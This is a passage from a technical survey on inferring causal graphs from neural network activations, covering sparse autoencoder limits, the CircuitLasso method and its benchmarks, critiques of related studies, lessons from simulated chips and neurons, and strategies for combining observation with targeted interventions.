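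The size of an SAE's reconstruction error doesn't show how much that error matters to the network. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) provides some evidence of this. Li changed one SAE feature in a small language model and predicted the effect on the SAE features two layers later. A prediction that followed the whole residual stream had a relative error of 0.053, where predicting no change would score 1. When Li passed on only the change in the middle layer's SAE features, the error was 0.884. Leaving out the reconstruction error therefore lost most of the information needed for the prediction.

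Part of this loss arises because these SAEs keep only the strongest features. In 74% to 89% of cases, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE kept. A feature's value changes abruptly when it enters or leaves this selection, even if the activation is nearly the same, and the reconstruction error changes to compensate. So the missing part contains more than concepts that the SAE failed to learn.

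A researcher can calculate the reconstruction error exactly and include it among the variables. But the error is a long list of unlabelled numbers, and adding it would restore sufficiency for that layer only by making the data closer to deterministic.

### Features that change between training runs

SAE training starts from random values, so a different random seed can produce different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none.

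The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them did little harm to the SAE's reconstruction or the model's predictions. But they weren't just noise, because the unstable features from different runs covered roughly the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs often choose different axes within a shared region. This matters for causal discovery because, in the neuron example, a researcher whose run finds $f_1$ and $f_2$ will report two arrows, while one whose run finds $n_1$ and $n_2$ will report four.

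Li tested how well graphs computed from the model's derivatives carry over between seeds. Matching each feature direction in one SAE to at most one in the other reproduced 22% of the graph, measured by squared edge strengths. Allowing combinations of several directions raised this to 57%. Comparing the two graphs feature by feature therefore misses much of what they share.

Delisle and Tan found that the features that seem most important can be the least stable. They ranked features by how much zeroing each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

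They trace this to the dominant direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction with one feature that points along it, or with several features that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. Each run finds a different set. Zeroing one of these features breaks the cancellation, which damages the model's predictions and makes the feature look important. Removing only the component outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models they checked.

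This is consistent with the finding that unstable features generally matter little, because the features responsible are only about 1% of the total, and importance and stability had a weak positive correlation across all features. But a researcher who can analyze only 50 variables might well choose the top 50 by importance, and in an affected model most of those would be artefacts of one training run.

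The problem is fairly easy to fix. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Excluding from the ranking any feature that points partly along the dominant direction worked about as well and required no retraining. Neither fix makes the whole set of features stable, as between 44% and 68% of all features reappeared.

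### When concepts can be recovered from activations

Causal representation learning studies when hidden variables can be recovered from data that mixes them. Suppose concepts $c$ produce activations $a = g(c)$ through an unknown function $g$, and we look for a function φ that gets the concepts back. The best realistic result is

$$\varphi(a) = PDc,$$

where $D$ rescales each concept and $P$ changes their order. We would then know the concepts up to permutation and scaling, but would still have to work out what each one means.

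Good reconstruction alone can't achieve this. If an encoder $r$ and a decoder $q$ reconstruct the activations, we can scramble the encoder's output with any invertible function $h$ and have the decoder unscramble it:

$$q(r(a)) = (q \circ h)\big((h^{-1} \circ r)(a)\big).$$

The reconstruction is identical but the variables are different. Preferring sparse variables rules out many scrambled versions, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions can score about equally well. They distinguish three levels of ambiguity, which have different consequences for a causal graph:

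| What remains unknown | Consequence for the graph |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear mixture of the concepts, plus a shift | Arrows can appear or disappear |
| The axes within each group of related concepts | Arrows between whole groups are meaningful, but those between single variables may not be |
| Only the order and scale of the concepts | The arrows stay the same, but their strengths change |

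Extra data can reduce the ambiguity. Sparse shift autoencoders, one method that Joshi and colleagues describe, learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. In the neuron example, if two texts differ only in $f_1$, both neurons change by the same amount. If they differ only in $f_2$, the neurons change by equal and opposite amounts. Plotting the changes for many such pairs gives two lines, which are the axes of the original concepts.

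If $f_1$ and $f_2$ always changed together by the same amount, only $n_1$ would change, and we would mistake the mixture for a single concept. In the same way, the method can't separate sentiment from topic if every pair of texts changes both. We need suitable texts for this approach, but we don't have to alter the network's activations.

Goyal and colleagues use the model's behaviour instead of paired texts. Their example is a model that predicts from a short biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. Its answer is usually yes for lawyers and no for painters, but depends on gender for accountants. This gives four classes of behaviour.

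If a linear function of the concepts determines the relative log-probabilities of the classes, the concepts can be recovered up to a linear mixture and a shift. They can provably be recovered up to permutation and scaling if, for each concept, there is also a pair of classes that the model can move between by changing that concept alone.

In a simulation with two concepts and linear mixing, the recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary autoencoder. With three concepts and complicated nonlinear mixing, the figures were 0.89 and 0.78. These are good results, but a language model represents far more than two or three concepts. Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to refusals by a real model, but acknowledge that they couldn't verify the assumptions in that case.

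### Can a formal method validate the choice?

Some people argue that the choice of variables is unavoidably subjective. Causal inference compares graphs over variables that somebody has already defined, so it can't be used to test whether the definitions are good. For example, a researcher must decide what counts as truthful before claiming that an attention head makes a model truthful. Learning the variables from data still requires judgment, because somebody has to choose the dataset and the algorithm, then decide whether the results look right. On this view, researchers should define each variable in ordinary language, check many samples by hand and publish their labelling procedure.

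Philosophers have a similar debate about interventionism, the theory that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the theory doesn't effectively constrain which variables to use. Automatically labelling a network's features doesn't solve the problem, because, as Joshi and colleagues note, the labels can score well even on random structure.

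The best reply is that people do choose the variables, but this doesn't make the results subjective. The graph with two arrows and the graph with four describe the same network, and each correctly predicts what happens when we set its own variables. Similarly, a car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we have chosen that, there is a right answer. According to *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022), the philosopher James Woodward originally defined causation relative to a set of variables, though he later dropped this relativity from his most general definition.

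Formal tests can also rule out some choices. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a LessWrong post, discusses conditions for translating a network's raw variables into higher-level ones. The basic requirement is that intervening on the raw variables and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention. Total cholesterol fails this test if LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it, because the same rise in the total can make heart disease more or less likely. However, both $f_1, f_2$ and $n_1, n_2$ pass, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

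Joshi and colleagues add that what we can discover depends on how we can interact with the system. Two iron filings may look and weigh the same although only one is magnetized, and we need a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, to find out whether a model represents sentiment separately from topic, we need texts where one changes without the other.

Choosing variables is partly subjective, because no theorem can show that a recovered variable is what people mean by "truthful". But researchers can test some aspects of the choice. They can retrain the sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a different seed to see whether the same causal arrows appear, and read samples to check whether the labels fit.

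## What has been tried, and what it found

Few researchers have inferred a causal graph from a neural network's recorded activations, and even fewer have checked the result against a network whose structure they already knew. In an early precursor from 2018, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg trained autoencoders on an image classifier's activations and built a Bayesian causal model over the concepts the autoencoders extracted. The most thorough attempt on language models so far is CircuitLasso, the regression method by Yin and colleagues that uses the order of the network's layers as the causal order.

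### How CircuitLasso works

Lasso is another name for linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty. CircuitLasso applies it in four steps:

1. Run the network on many texts, record the activations at a set of locations (such as the outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs), and average them over the tokens of each text.
2. Sort the locations into the order in which the network computes them.
3. Predict the activations at each location from those at all earlier locations, with a penalty that pushes weak weights to zero.
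4. Read the circuit off the weights that remain.

If $X$ is the table of recorded activations and $A$ is the matrix of weights, the method minimizes

$$\lVert X - A^\top X \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1,$$

while keeping every weight for a backward arrow at zero. The result can't contain a cycle, so CircuitLasso doesn't need an acyclicity function like the one in NOTEARS. The problem also splits into a separate regression for each location, and these regressions have no local optima in which a search could get stuck.

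CircuitLasso needs only one ordinary run of the network per text and no gradients, but the computation for its regressions grows with the square of the number of locations recorded. Yin and colleagues can therefore guarantee that it is faster than the best gradient-based method only when the texts are long enough relative to the number of locations.

In their main comparison, they recorded the network's internal values on the same clean and corrupted texts that the rival methods use for patching. These data are still observational, because the recording didn't alter any of those values. But the texts were designed to make the task-relevant variables vary, so recordings from ordinary text might be less informative.

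### Results on networks with known circuits

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a collection of 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits. They used its 16 main synthetic tasks and one realistic task, indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, a model completes a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The comparison methods were two versions of attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each edge's effect from the slope at one point. EAP-ig averages the slope over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs, which helps when causes are redundant. In the earlier example with $B = \min(1, A_1 + A_2)$, suppose both units go gradually from on to off. The slope is 0 over the first half of the change and 1 over the second, so EAP-ig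 assigns half of the effect to each unit, while EAP assigns none to either.

Yin and colleagues counted errors using structural Hamming distance. The known order rules out reversed edges, so the distance is the number of missed edges plus the number of false ones.

| Method | Errors per synthetic task | Missed | False | Errors on IOI | Mean over all 17 tasks | Runtime per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
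| EAP | 3.08 | 2.23 | 0.85 | About 12 | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-ig | 2.19 | 1.65 | 0.54 | About 16 | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso | 2.34 | 1.90 | 0.44 | About 16 | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| Empty graph | 3.31 | 3.31 | 0 | | | |

The IOI column is calculated from the difference between the average over all 17 tasks and the results on the 16 synthetic tasks. The last row shows what a method would score if it reported no edges.

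On average, CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-ig and three times as fast. They made the same number of errors on 11 of the 16 synthetic tasks. A version of CircuitLasso that allows nonlinear relationships averaged 2.84 errors over the 17 tasks, slightly fewer than EAP-ig, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear version.

CircuitLasso compares less favorably with the empty graph. The true circuits in the synthetic tasks have only two to eight edges, so a method that reported no edges would average 3.31 errors per task, about one more than CircuitLasso. CircuitLasso made fewer errors than the empty graph on 11 tasks, the same number on two and more on three. On the hardest task, which has eight true edges, CircuitLasso and EAP-ig each made 11 errors, compared with eight for the empty graph.

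About 81% of CircuitLasso's errors on the synthetic tasks were missed edges. Over all 16 tasks, it found about 43% of the true edges, compared with 50% for EAP-ig and 33% for EAP. In the nine tasks with just two true edges, CircuitLasso found one true edge in seven tasks and neither in the other two, while EAP-ig found one in all nine.

We would expect near-copies to cause missed edges, because an ℓ1 penalty tends to drop one of two predictors that carry the same information. But EAP-ig missed many edges too, and it doesn't use regression, so near-copies are at most part of the explanation. The results also don't show how close CircuitLasso comes to real patching, since both methods it was compared with only approximate patching.

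Yin and colleagues consider false edges a bigger problem in practice than missed ones, and CircuitLasso produced the fewest false edges of the three methods on the synthetic tasks. This is encouraging, but these networks perform narrow tasks on texts designed for them. Ordinary text contains many more common causes, which are the main source of false edges.

### From known circuits to SAE features

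Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to SAE features in GPT-2 small, where nobody knows the true graph. They recorded feature activations on 8,551 sentences from a dataset that linguists had labeled as grammatical or not, and regressed each layer's features on the previous layer's.

Each layer has 32,768 features, nearly four times the number of sentences, so without the penalty, infinitely many combinations of weights could fit a feature perfectly, even if no features were copies of each other. The penalty favors combinations with small weights, which need not be the causal ones.

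Sentences like "He said that himself was hungry", which is in the dataset, could have produced the spurious edge from "hunger/thirst" to "-self". Yin and colleagues checked the features' labels by changing words. In that sentence, "himself" activates the "-self" feature at 1.35, and replacing it with "him" reduces the activation to 0. This supports the label but doesn't show whether the hunger feature affects the "-self" feature.

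To connect the graph to grammaticality, they trained one more penalized regression, which predicts the linguists' judgments from the last layer's features. It classified 95.7% of the training sentences correctly but only 72.8% of the test sentences. With a penalty strong enough to shrink nearly all the weights to zero, test accuracy was still 69.1%, presumably because about that share of the sentences is grammatical. The graph therefore ends in a classifier that is only slightly better than always giving the more common answer, and that classifier isn't part of GPT-2.

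They also measured how much of the prediction survives when only the circuit is kept and when the circuit is removed. Circuit researchers call the first measure faithfulness, which is unrelated to the causal discovery assumption of the same name. When Yin and colleagues removed features in GPT-2 itself, their circuit did about as well as one found by intervention. However, they removed edges by setting weights to zero in their own linear model. Unlike the feature experiments, the edge experiments are therefore not evidence about GPT-2 and only show which weights the linear model relies on.

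### The debiasing test

Yin and colleagues also tried to remove gender bias from a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Gender perfectly predicts profession in the training data, where, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, but the two are unrelated in the test data. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced this test for SHIFT, a method that uses interventions to find the SAE features a classifier depends on, so that a person can identify and remove the irrelevant ones.

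CircuitLasso replaces the interventions with a penalized regression of profession on the features of one layer. A person looks through the features with the largest weights and sets the gender-related ones to zero. The classifier can then be used as it is or retrained on the remaining features. The table gives its accuracy on the balanced test data.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
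|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| Ordinary probe on a few SAE features | 84.0% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.7% |

CircuitLasso was slightly more accurate than SHIFT and about seven to eight times as fast. On Gemma-2-9B, it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time a person needs to interpret the features.

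This result is useful, but it doesn't test causal discovery. The method uses one layer and one outcome, so there is no graph between features to check. A feature that only correlates with gender is also a good candidate for removal. Yin and colleagues largely agree, calling the test a demonstration of usefulness and attributing the small gain in accuracy to the SAE features.

### What Yin and colleagues claim

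A graph is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Yin and colleagues don't claim identifiability for CircuitLasso. They accept that transformers only approximately satisfy the conditions the relevant theorems require, which are causal sufficiency, suitable independent noise and correct equations. In their model, the noise term represents the error from treating a nonlinear network as linear.

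They defend the linear model by arguing that a real dependency will generically leave a nonzero weight. Like the usual defence of faithfulness, this argument holds only generically, and the earlier example of variables that depend on the square of another is an exception.

The argument also shows only that a real dependency usually produces a nonzero weight. A nonzero weight can appear without one. Yin and colleagues call their graph a conservative map of the strongest dependencies because the penalty removes weak ones. However, a common cause can produce a strong correlation, which the penalty will keep.

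### Causal Concept Graphs

CircuitLasso at least records variables that could affect each other, whereas *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) inferred a graph among features of a single layer.

One study ran GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer language model, on 300 questions from each of three reasoning datasets. It averaged the layer 12 activations over each question and trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features, exactly 13 of which are active on any question. It then used a method like NOTEARS to fit a linear graph to the 64 features that were active most often. The three graphs, one per dataset, had between 226 and 260 arrows.

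Features at the same point in a layer can't affect each other within a single pass, so none of these arrows can represent a direct effect in the network. Meherab and colleagues list using a single layer as a limitation, but their concern is that reasoning probably spans several layers.

They evaluate the graphs with a Causal Fidelity Score, which compares the effect of ablating features with many outgoing arrows to the effect of ablating randomly chosen ones. The graphs averaged 5.65, compared with 3.38 for features chosen by variance, 2.48 for features chosen by size of activation, and 1.03 for random features. According to the published formula, the ablation takes place inside the fitted linear model and GPT-2 is never rerun, so the scores are not evidence from intervening on GPT-2 itself.

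We can see this by working through the formula. Let $c_{ti}$ be the activation of feature $i$ on question $t$, and let $w_{ij}$ be the fitted strength of the arrow from $i$ to $j$. The linear model predicts feature $j$ as

$$\hat c_{tj} = \sum_i c_{ti}\, w_{ij}.$$

Setting feature $i$ to zero removes one term from this sum, $c_{ti} w_{ij}$. The score adds up the change over all questions and averages it over $D_i$, the set of features that $i$ points to with a strength above 0.01. The "effect" of ablating feature $i$ is therefore

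$$\Delta_i = \Big(\sum_t c_{ti}\Big) \times \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{j \in D_i} w_{ij},$$

which is the feature's total activation multiplied by the average strength of its outgoing arrows. If a feature has a total activation of 50 and three outgoing arrows with strengths 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, its effect is 10. It would still be 10 if zeroing the feature in GPT-2 changed nothing.

The score is the average ratio of a chosen feature's effect to a random feature's effect, with each ratio capped at 10. A random feature with no outgoing arrows has no effect, so the ratio is set to 10. Meherab and colleagues report that this happened often and conclude that the true score is higher. But a score of 5.65 could also arise if about half the ratios were capped and, in the other half, the chosen features had no more effect than random ones.

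The random baseline is also hard to explain. Suppose a fifth of the features had no outgoing arrows. Then 16% of random feature pairs would have a ratio of 10, and the pairs in which both features have arrows would average at least 1. The overall average would be at least 2.2, but the reported figure is 1.03 on all three datasets. Perhaps the code differs from the formula.

If the formula is right, the score shows that features with many arrows in the fitted graph also have large effects there. The score could be just as high if every arrow came from a common cause. Rerunning GPT-2 with a feature set to zero wouldn't validate these graphs, because the layer's other activations wouldn't change. A proper test would need arrows that lead to features in a later layer.

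The prompts from LogiQA, a dataset of logic puzzles, have word counts close to zero, which Meherab and colleagues attribute to the dataset storing each puzzle's context in a separate field. They interpret the chain-like LogiQA graph as a sign of sequential deduction, but GPT-2 had hardly anything to deduce from if it received only those prompts.

### Predicting behaviour without finding its cause

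Observation has had more success at predicting behaviour. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) expanded the parenthesis study by Kaufmann and colleagues, then tested whether the attention patterns cause the behaviour they predict.

Researchers trained 270 small models on strings that two rules classify identically. The first rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The second also requires proper nesting, so closing parentheses can never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right. The training data included no strings like ")(", which the first rule accepts and the second rejects.

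Some attention heads distinguish positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones from other positions. Models in which at least one head did this on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. A similar pattern predicted the behaviour of 79 models that had learned to turn English statements into questions.

Li and colleagues then removed the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Parenthesis models whose heads consistently attend to the violations became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected. The more common type of head switches between violations and other positions depending on how the string ends. Models with these heads became better at applying the nesting rule, even though the two types of head predict that rule about equally well. In the English models, removing the predictive pattern made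 hardly any difference.

This fits a common-cause explanation, in which something about how training went may lead a model both to learn the nesting rule and to develop these heads. The heads would then be a sign that the model has learned the rule, but they would not implement it. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads could be side effects of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

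The ablation evidence is not conclusive. The same ablation reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on ordinary and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits make up for the loss on ordinary strings. Even so, removing heads one at a time and replacing activations with averages gave the same contrast between the two types of head.

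Their observations also vary across models, whereas causal discovery inside a network uses observations that vary across inputs. So successful prediction across models is no evidence that PC or CircuitLasso would find the right arrows within one model.

### A microprocessor with known wiring

Neuroscientists have been trying to infer connections from activity for longer, and some have tested their methods on systems they fully understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a simulation of the chip that ran early computers and games consoles. They recorded all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

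Like a neural network, the chip is deterministic, and researchers can record everything in it and collect practically unlimited data. Unlike a single pass of a transformer, it runs in a loop, so its parts can affect each other in both directions.

Jonas and Kording averaged the activity within five regions and applied Granger causality, which asks whether the past of one signal helps predict the future of another. Some of the resulting arrows were right:

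| Finding | Correct? |
|---|---|
| The decoder (which interprets instructions) affects the status bits | Yes |
| The registers (which hold data) affect the accumulator (which holds results) | Yes |
| The two parts of the decoder affect each other in Donkey Kong | No |
| The accumulator does not affect the registers in Pitfall | No |

A researcher without the wiring diagram couldn't have told which were which. Averaging over regions probably made the task harder, since each region mixes many transistors with different functions. The recordings also covered only the startup of each game, so they captured only a small part of what the chip can do.

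Most pairs of individual transistors were only weakly correlated, although the activity of the whole group was far from independent. Logic circuits can easily produce this pattern. For example, the output of a one-bit adder is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If the inputs are independent and each is on half the time, the output is on half the time whatever the value of either input alone. Each input is therefore independent of the output, even though together they determine it exactly. PC would delete the arrows from both inputs to the output in its first round, however much data it had, because this circuit violates faithfulness.

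Intervention didn't reveal how the chip works either. Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game, and removing any one of a smaller group stopped only one game. The transistors in this last group perform simple operations, such as addition, that one game happened to need during startup and another didn't, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. The interventions correctly measured what happens when a transistor is missing, but that wasn't enough to explain its function.

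I would not read too much into this as a test of modern causal discovery, since the study deliberately used standard neuroscience methods without tailoring them to the chip. But it does show that complete recordings and unlimited data don't guarantee a correct graph.

### Simulated networks of neurons

Brains are closer to artificial networks than microprocessors are, and simulated neurons allow the same kind of check. *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (Das and Fiete, 2020) studies networks whose neurons strongly affect each other through loops. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) reports that the connections inferred in such networks are systematically wrong however much data there is, even if the researcher records every neuron.

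Another post, Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020), attributes the problem to a mismatch between the real system and the model used for inference. When variables correlate strongly, a slightly wrong model fails to explain away all the indirect correlations, so the inferred network includes connections that don't exist.

A small example shows how this can happen without hidden variables or loops. Let A and N be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let B := A + 2N, and let C be 1 if B is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. The true graph is A → B → C, so A should be irrelevant to C once we know B.

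| A | N | B | C | (B − A)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The linear equation C = 0.5B − 0.5A fits all four cases perfectly, and gives A a direct effect as large as B's. The false arrow from A to C appears because a linear model can't represent the threshold, and the A term compensates for the misfit. Neurons and the units of artificial networks often have thresholds, so linear methods such as CircuitLasso can produce the same kind of error.

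Das and Fiete's networks have loops, unlike transformers, but both have similarly strong correlations. Their lab suggests that measuring activity just after suppressing it with a simple input could reduce the bias. This would require disturbing the system, though less precisely than setting individual neurons.

*Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* uses simulations and calculations to show that when several settings of a model fit the data equally well, the estimates can be consistently wrong. Averaging many estimates would not remove such errors. This resembles the earlier copying example, where the ℓ1 penalty always favoured the copy with the larger scale.

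*Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) suggests when inference might work better. It compares inferred connections with the known wiring of simulated neuron cultures, and notes that the inferred connections can change with the network's activity even if its wiring stays the same. Network-wide bursts are less informative than the activity between them, which better reflects the effects of single connections. By analogy, texts that activate only a few of the recorded features might be the most useful for separating direct effects in a language model, but nobody seems to have tested this.

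*Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (2026) derives formulas relating correlations to connections and uses them to infer the connections from the correlations. The formulas account for noise from the network's own activity, an advantage over methods that assume external noise. They hold under certain conditions on the connectivity, and applying them to recordings that omit some neurons would also require a model of those neurons' activity.

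### Controls for a recovered graph

These attempts suggest several checks that a graph should pass before anyone interprets it. When the true circuit is known, the easiest check is whether the graph matches it better than an empty graph does. When it isn't known, a researcher can shuffle each feature's values across texts, which destroys every relationship between features, and run the algorithm again. The algorithm will still find some edges by chance. With 64 features there are 2,016 pairs, and tests at the 1% level would find a dependence in about 20 of them. If the graph from the original data has only slightly more edges than that, there is little in it to interpret.

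A more demanding version shuffles values only among texts on the same topic. This breaks any direct link between two features but preserves correlations that come from the topic. If the edge from "hunger/thirst" to "-self" survived this shuffle, the topic alone could explain it.

Another control is to repeat the analysis on a randomly initialized network with the same architecture. Its activations will still correlate on ordinary text, even though it has learned nothing. If the trained network's graph has no more structure than the random network's graph, it mostly describes the texts and the architecture.

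An edge that appears in both the trained and random networks may still be real, because units in a random network do affect later units. The control tests whether a graph reveals something that training produced, so a graph can fail it even if every edge is correct. The control works best for attention heads and other components that have the same position in both networks. SAE features have no natural counterpart in a random network, so researchers can compare only overall properties, such as the number of edges and how well they replicate.

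Because the order of computation in a network is known, researchers can use it to check inferred directions without intervening. They can hide the order from the algorithm, give it features from several layers, and count how many of its arrows point from earlier layers to later ones. Guessing would get about half of them right. The features need to be rescaled to equal variance first, so that their scale doesn't reveal the order. A good result would suggest that the data contain information about direction, but common causes could still account for some of the arrows.

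A single graph may also not fit all the texts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that existing methods assume, without testing, that a model performs each task by a single mechanism. Mixing different kinds of text can create false edges. Suppose the data contains two equally common kinds of text. Within each kind, two features are independent with variance 1, but both average 0 in one kind and 2 in the other. In the combined data they correlate at 0.5. Running the algorithm separately on each kind would remove the edge, provided the researcher can tell the two kinds apart.

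Other tests evaluate the circuit as a whole. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* formalizes three requirements for a circuit. It should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be localized in it, and it should contain nothing unnecessary. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand came close to meeting them. These tests are valuable, but a circuit can contain the right components and still have the wrong arrows between them.

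Predictive accuracy isn't a substitute either. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe can accurately predict a behaviour from a direction in the activations even when steering the model along that direction doesn't reliably change the behaviour.

The main weakness of observation is that it can mistake the effects of a common cause for cause and effect. The most direct test would be to build common causes into networks with known circuits. For example, two components could respond to the same property of the text, with one computed before the other but neither affecting the other. A method should find no edge between them when the shared cause is recorded. Researchers could then leave that cause out to measure how often the method mistakes such a pair for cause and effect.

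## Using observation and a few interventions together

One intervention would settle such a case, because changing the earlier component would leave the later one unchanged. Observation and intervention mostly fail in different ways, so a researcher can use a little of one to check the other.

### Risk by risk

| Problem | Recording undisturbed activations | Changing an activation |
|---|---|---|
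| States that no input produces | Never creates them | Often creates them |
| A model that reacts to the disturbance | Cannot happen | Possible |
| An unrecorded common cause | Can produce a false arrow | Doesn't distort the measured effect |
| A variable that exactly copies another | Cannot separate the two | Separates them, but in a state no input produces |
| Two effects that cancel | Can hide an arrow | Can hide an arrow, unless the experimenter holds one route fixed |
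| A backup that never acts on ordinary text | Leaves no trace | An ablation can expose it |
| Badly chosen variables | Misleading graph | Misleading experiment |
| Cost | One run per text | At least one more run per component and text |

Cancellation can hide causal effects from both observation and intervention. In the thermostat example, the heater compensates when the weather turns colder, so an experimenter who changes only the weather also sees no change in indoor temperature. To see the weather's effect, she would have to hold the heater's output fixed at the same time.

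Backup heads are the clearest case where observation fails. Suppose a main attention head writes a value h that lies between 1 and 3 on every ordinary text, and a backup head writes max(0, 1 − h). The backup's output is then always 0 on ordinary text, so it correlates with nothing, and recorded activations can't reveal the connection. Setting h to 0 reveals it, because the backup then writes 1.

Whether this counts as a discovery depends on the question. Somebody who wants to delete a behaviour needs to know about the backup, but somebody who wants to know how the network produces the behaviour on ordinary text doesn't. For the second person, the backup is one of the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues warn about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the absence of such pathways as an assumption of activation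 patching that usually goes unstated. Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on its causal assumptions, but they chose the papers by hand, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field.

Exact copies are harder to handle. In the earlier example, where b copies a and c copies b, raising b while holding a fixed shows whether c reads b or a. Recordings can't show this because a and b are equal on every input, but for the same reason, any experiment that separates them must put the network in a state it never reaches naturally. Interventions are better suited to hidden common causes, because the two variables usually vary separately and the researcher can often find a natural value to patch in.

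### Choosing where to intervene

Suppose the PC algorithm returns the undirected chain A – C – B. Three graphs remain possible, and they predict different responses to an intervention:

| Graph | If we change C | If we change A |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | Only B responds | C and B respond |
| A ← C ← B | Only A responds | Nothing responds |
| A ← C → B | A and B both respond | Nothing responds |

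Changing C identifies the true graph in every case, while changing A may leave two candidates, so an experimenter who knows the equivalence class can see that it is better to start with C. After each experiment, she can update the set of remaining graphs and use it to choose the next experiment. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) shows that this update takes linear time.

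Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to find the whole graph over N variables. Each of their experiments randomises some variables, replacing their values with independent random ones, and records the rest. What we learn about a pair depends on how many of the two we randomise:

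- If we randomise only X, we learn whether there is an arrow from X to Y. If there isn't, an arrow from Y to X is still possible.
- If we randomise neither, we learn whether they are connected.
- If we randomise both, we learn nothing about the pair.

It is therefore enough to randomise exactly one member of every pair in some experiment, and neither member in another. With eight variables, we can number them 0 to 7 in binary and run one experiment per digit, randomising the variables that have a 1 in that digit. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so three experiments cover every pair, and a fourth without any intervention shows which pairs are connected.

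| Variables randomised at once | Experiments needed in the worst case | For N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| One | $N - 1$ | 1,023 |
| Up to $k$, where $k < N/2$ | $\left(\frac{N}{k} - 1\right) + \frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k$ | 191 for $k = 16$ |
| Any number | $\log_2 N + 1$ | 11 |

These results assume no hidden common causes, no selection bias and no feedback. They also assume that every independence test gives the right answer, so they give the number of experiments needed, not the number of samples each experiment requires.

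A graph in which every variable is connected to every other requires the most experiments, and observing first often rules it out. *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2012) proves that $\lceil \log_2 \omega \rceil$ experiments are enough once we know the equivalence class, where ω is the size of the largest group of variables all joined to each other by undirected edges. If no group has more than four members, two experiments are enough for 1,024 variables. For the chain A – C – B, ω is 2, so one experiment is enough.

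Randomising many variables at once reduces the number of experiments needed, but it also disrupts a neural network the most. Giving 512 activations independent random values would produce combinations that no text produces. Changing one component at a time disrupts the network less but takes far more experiments.

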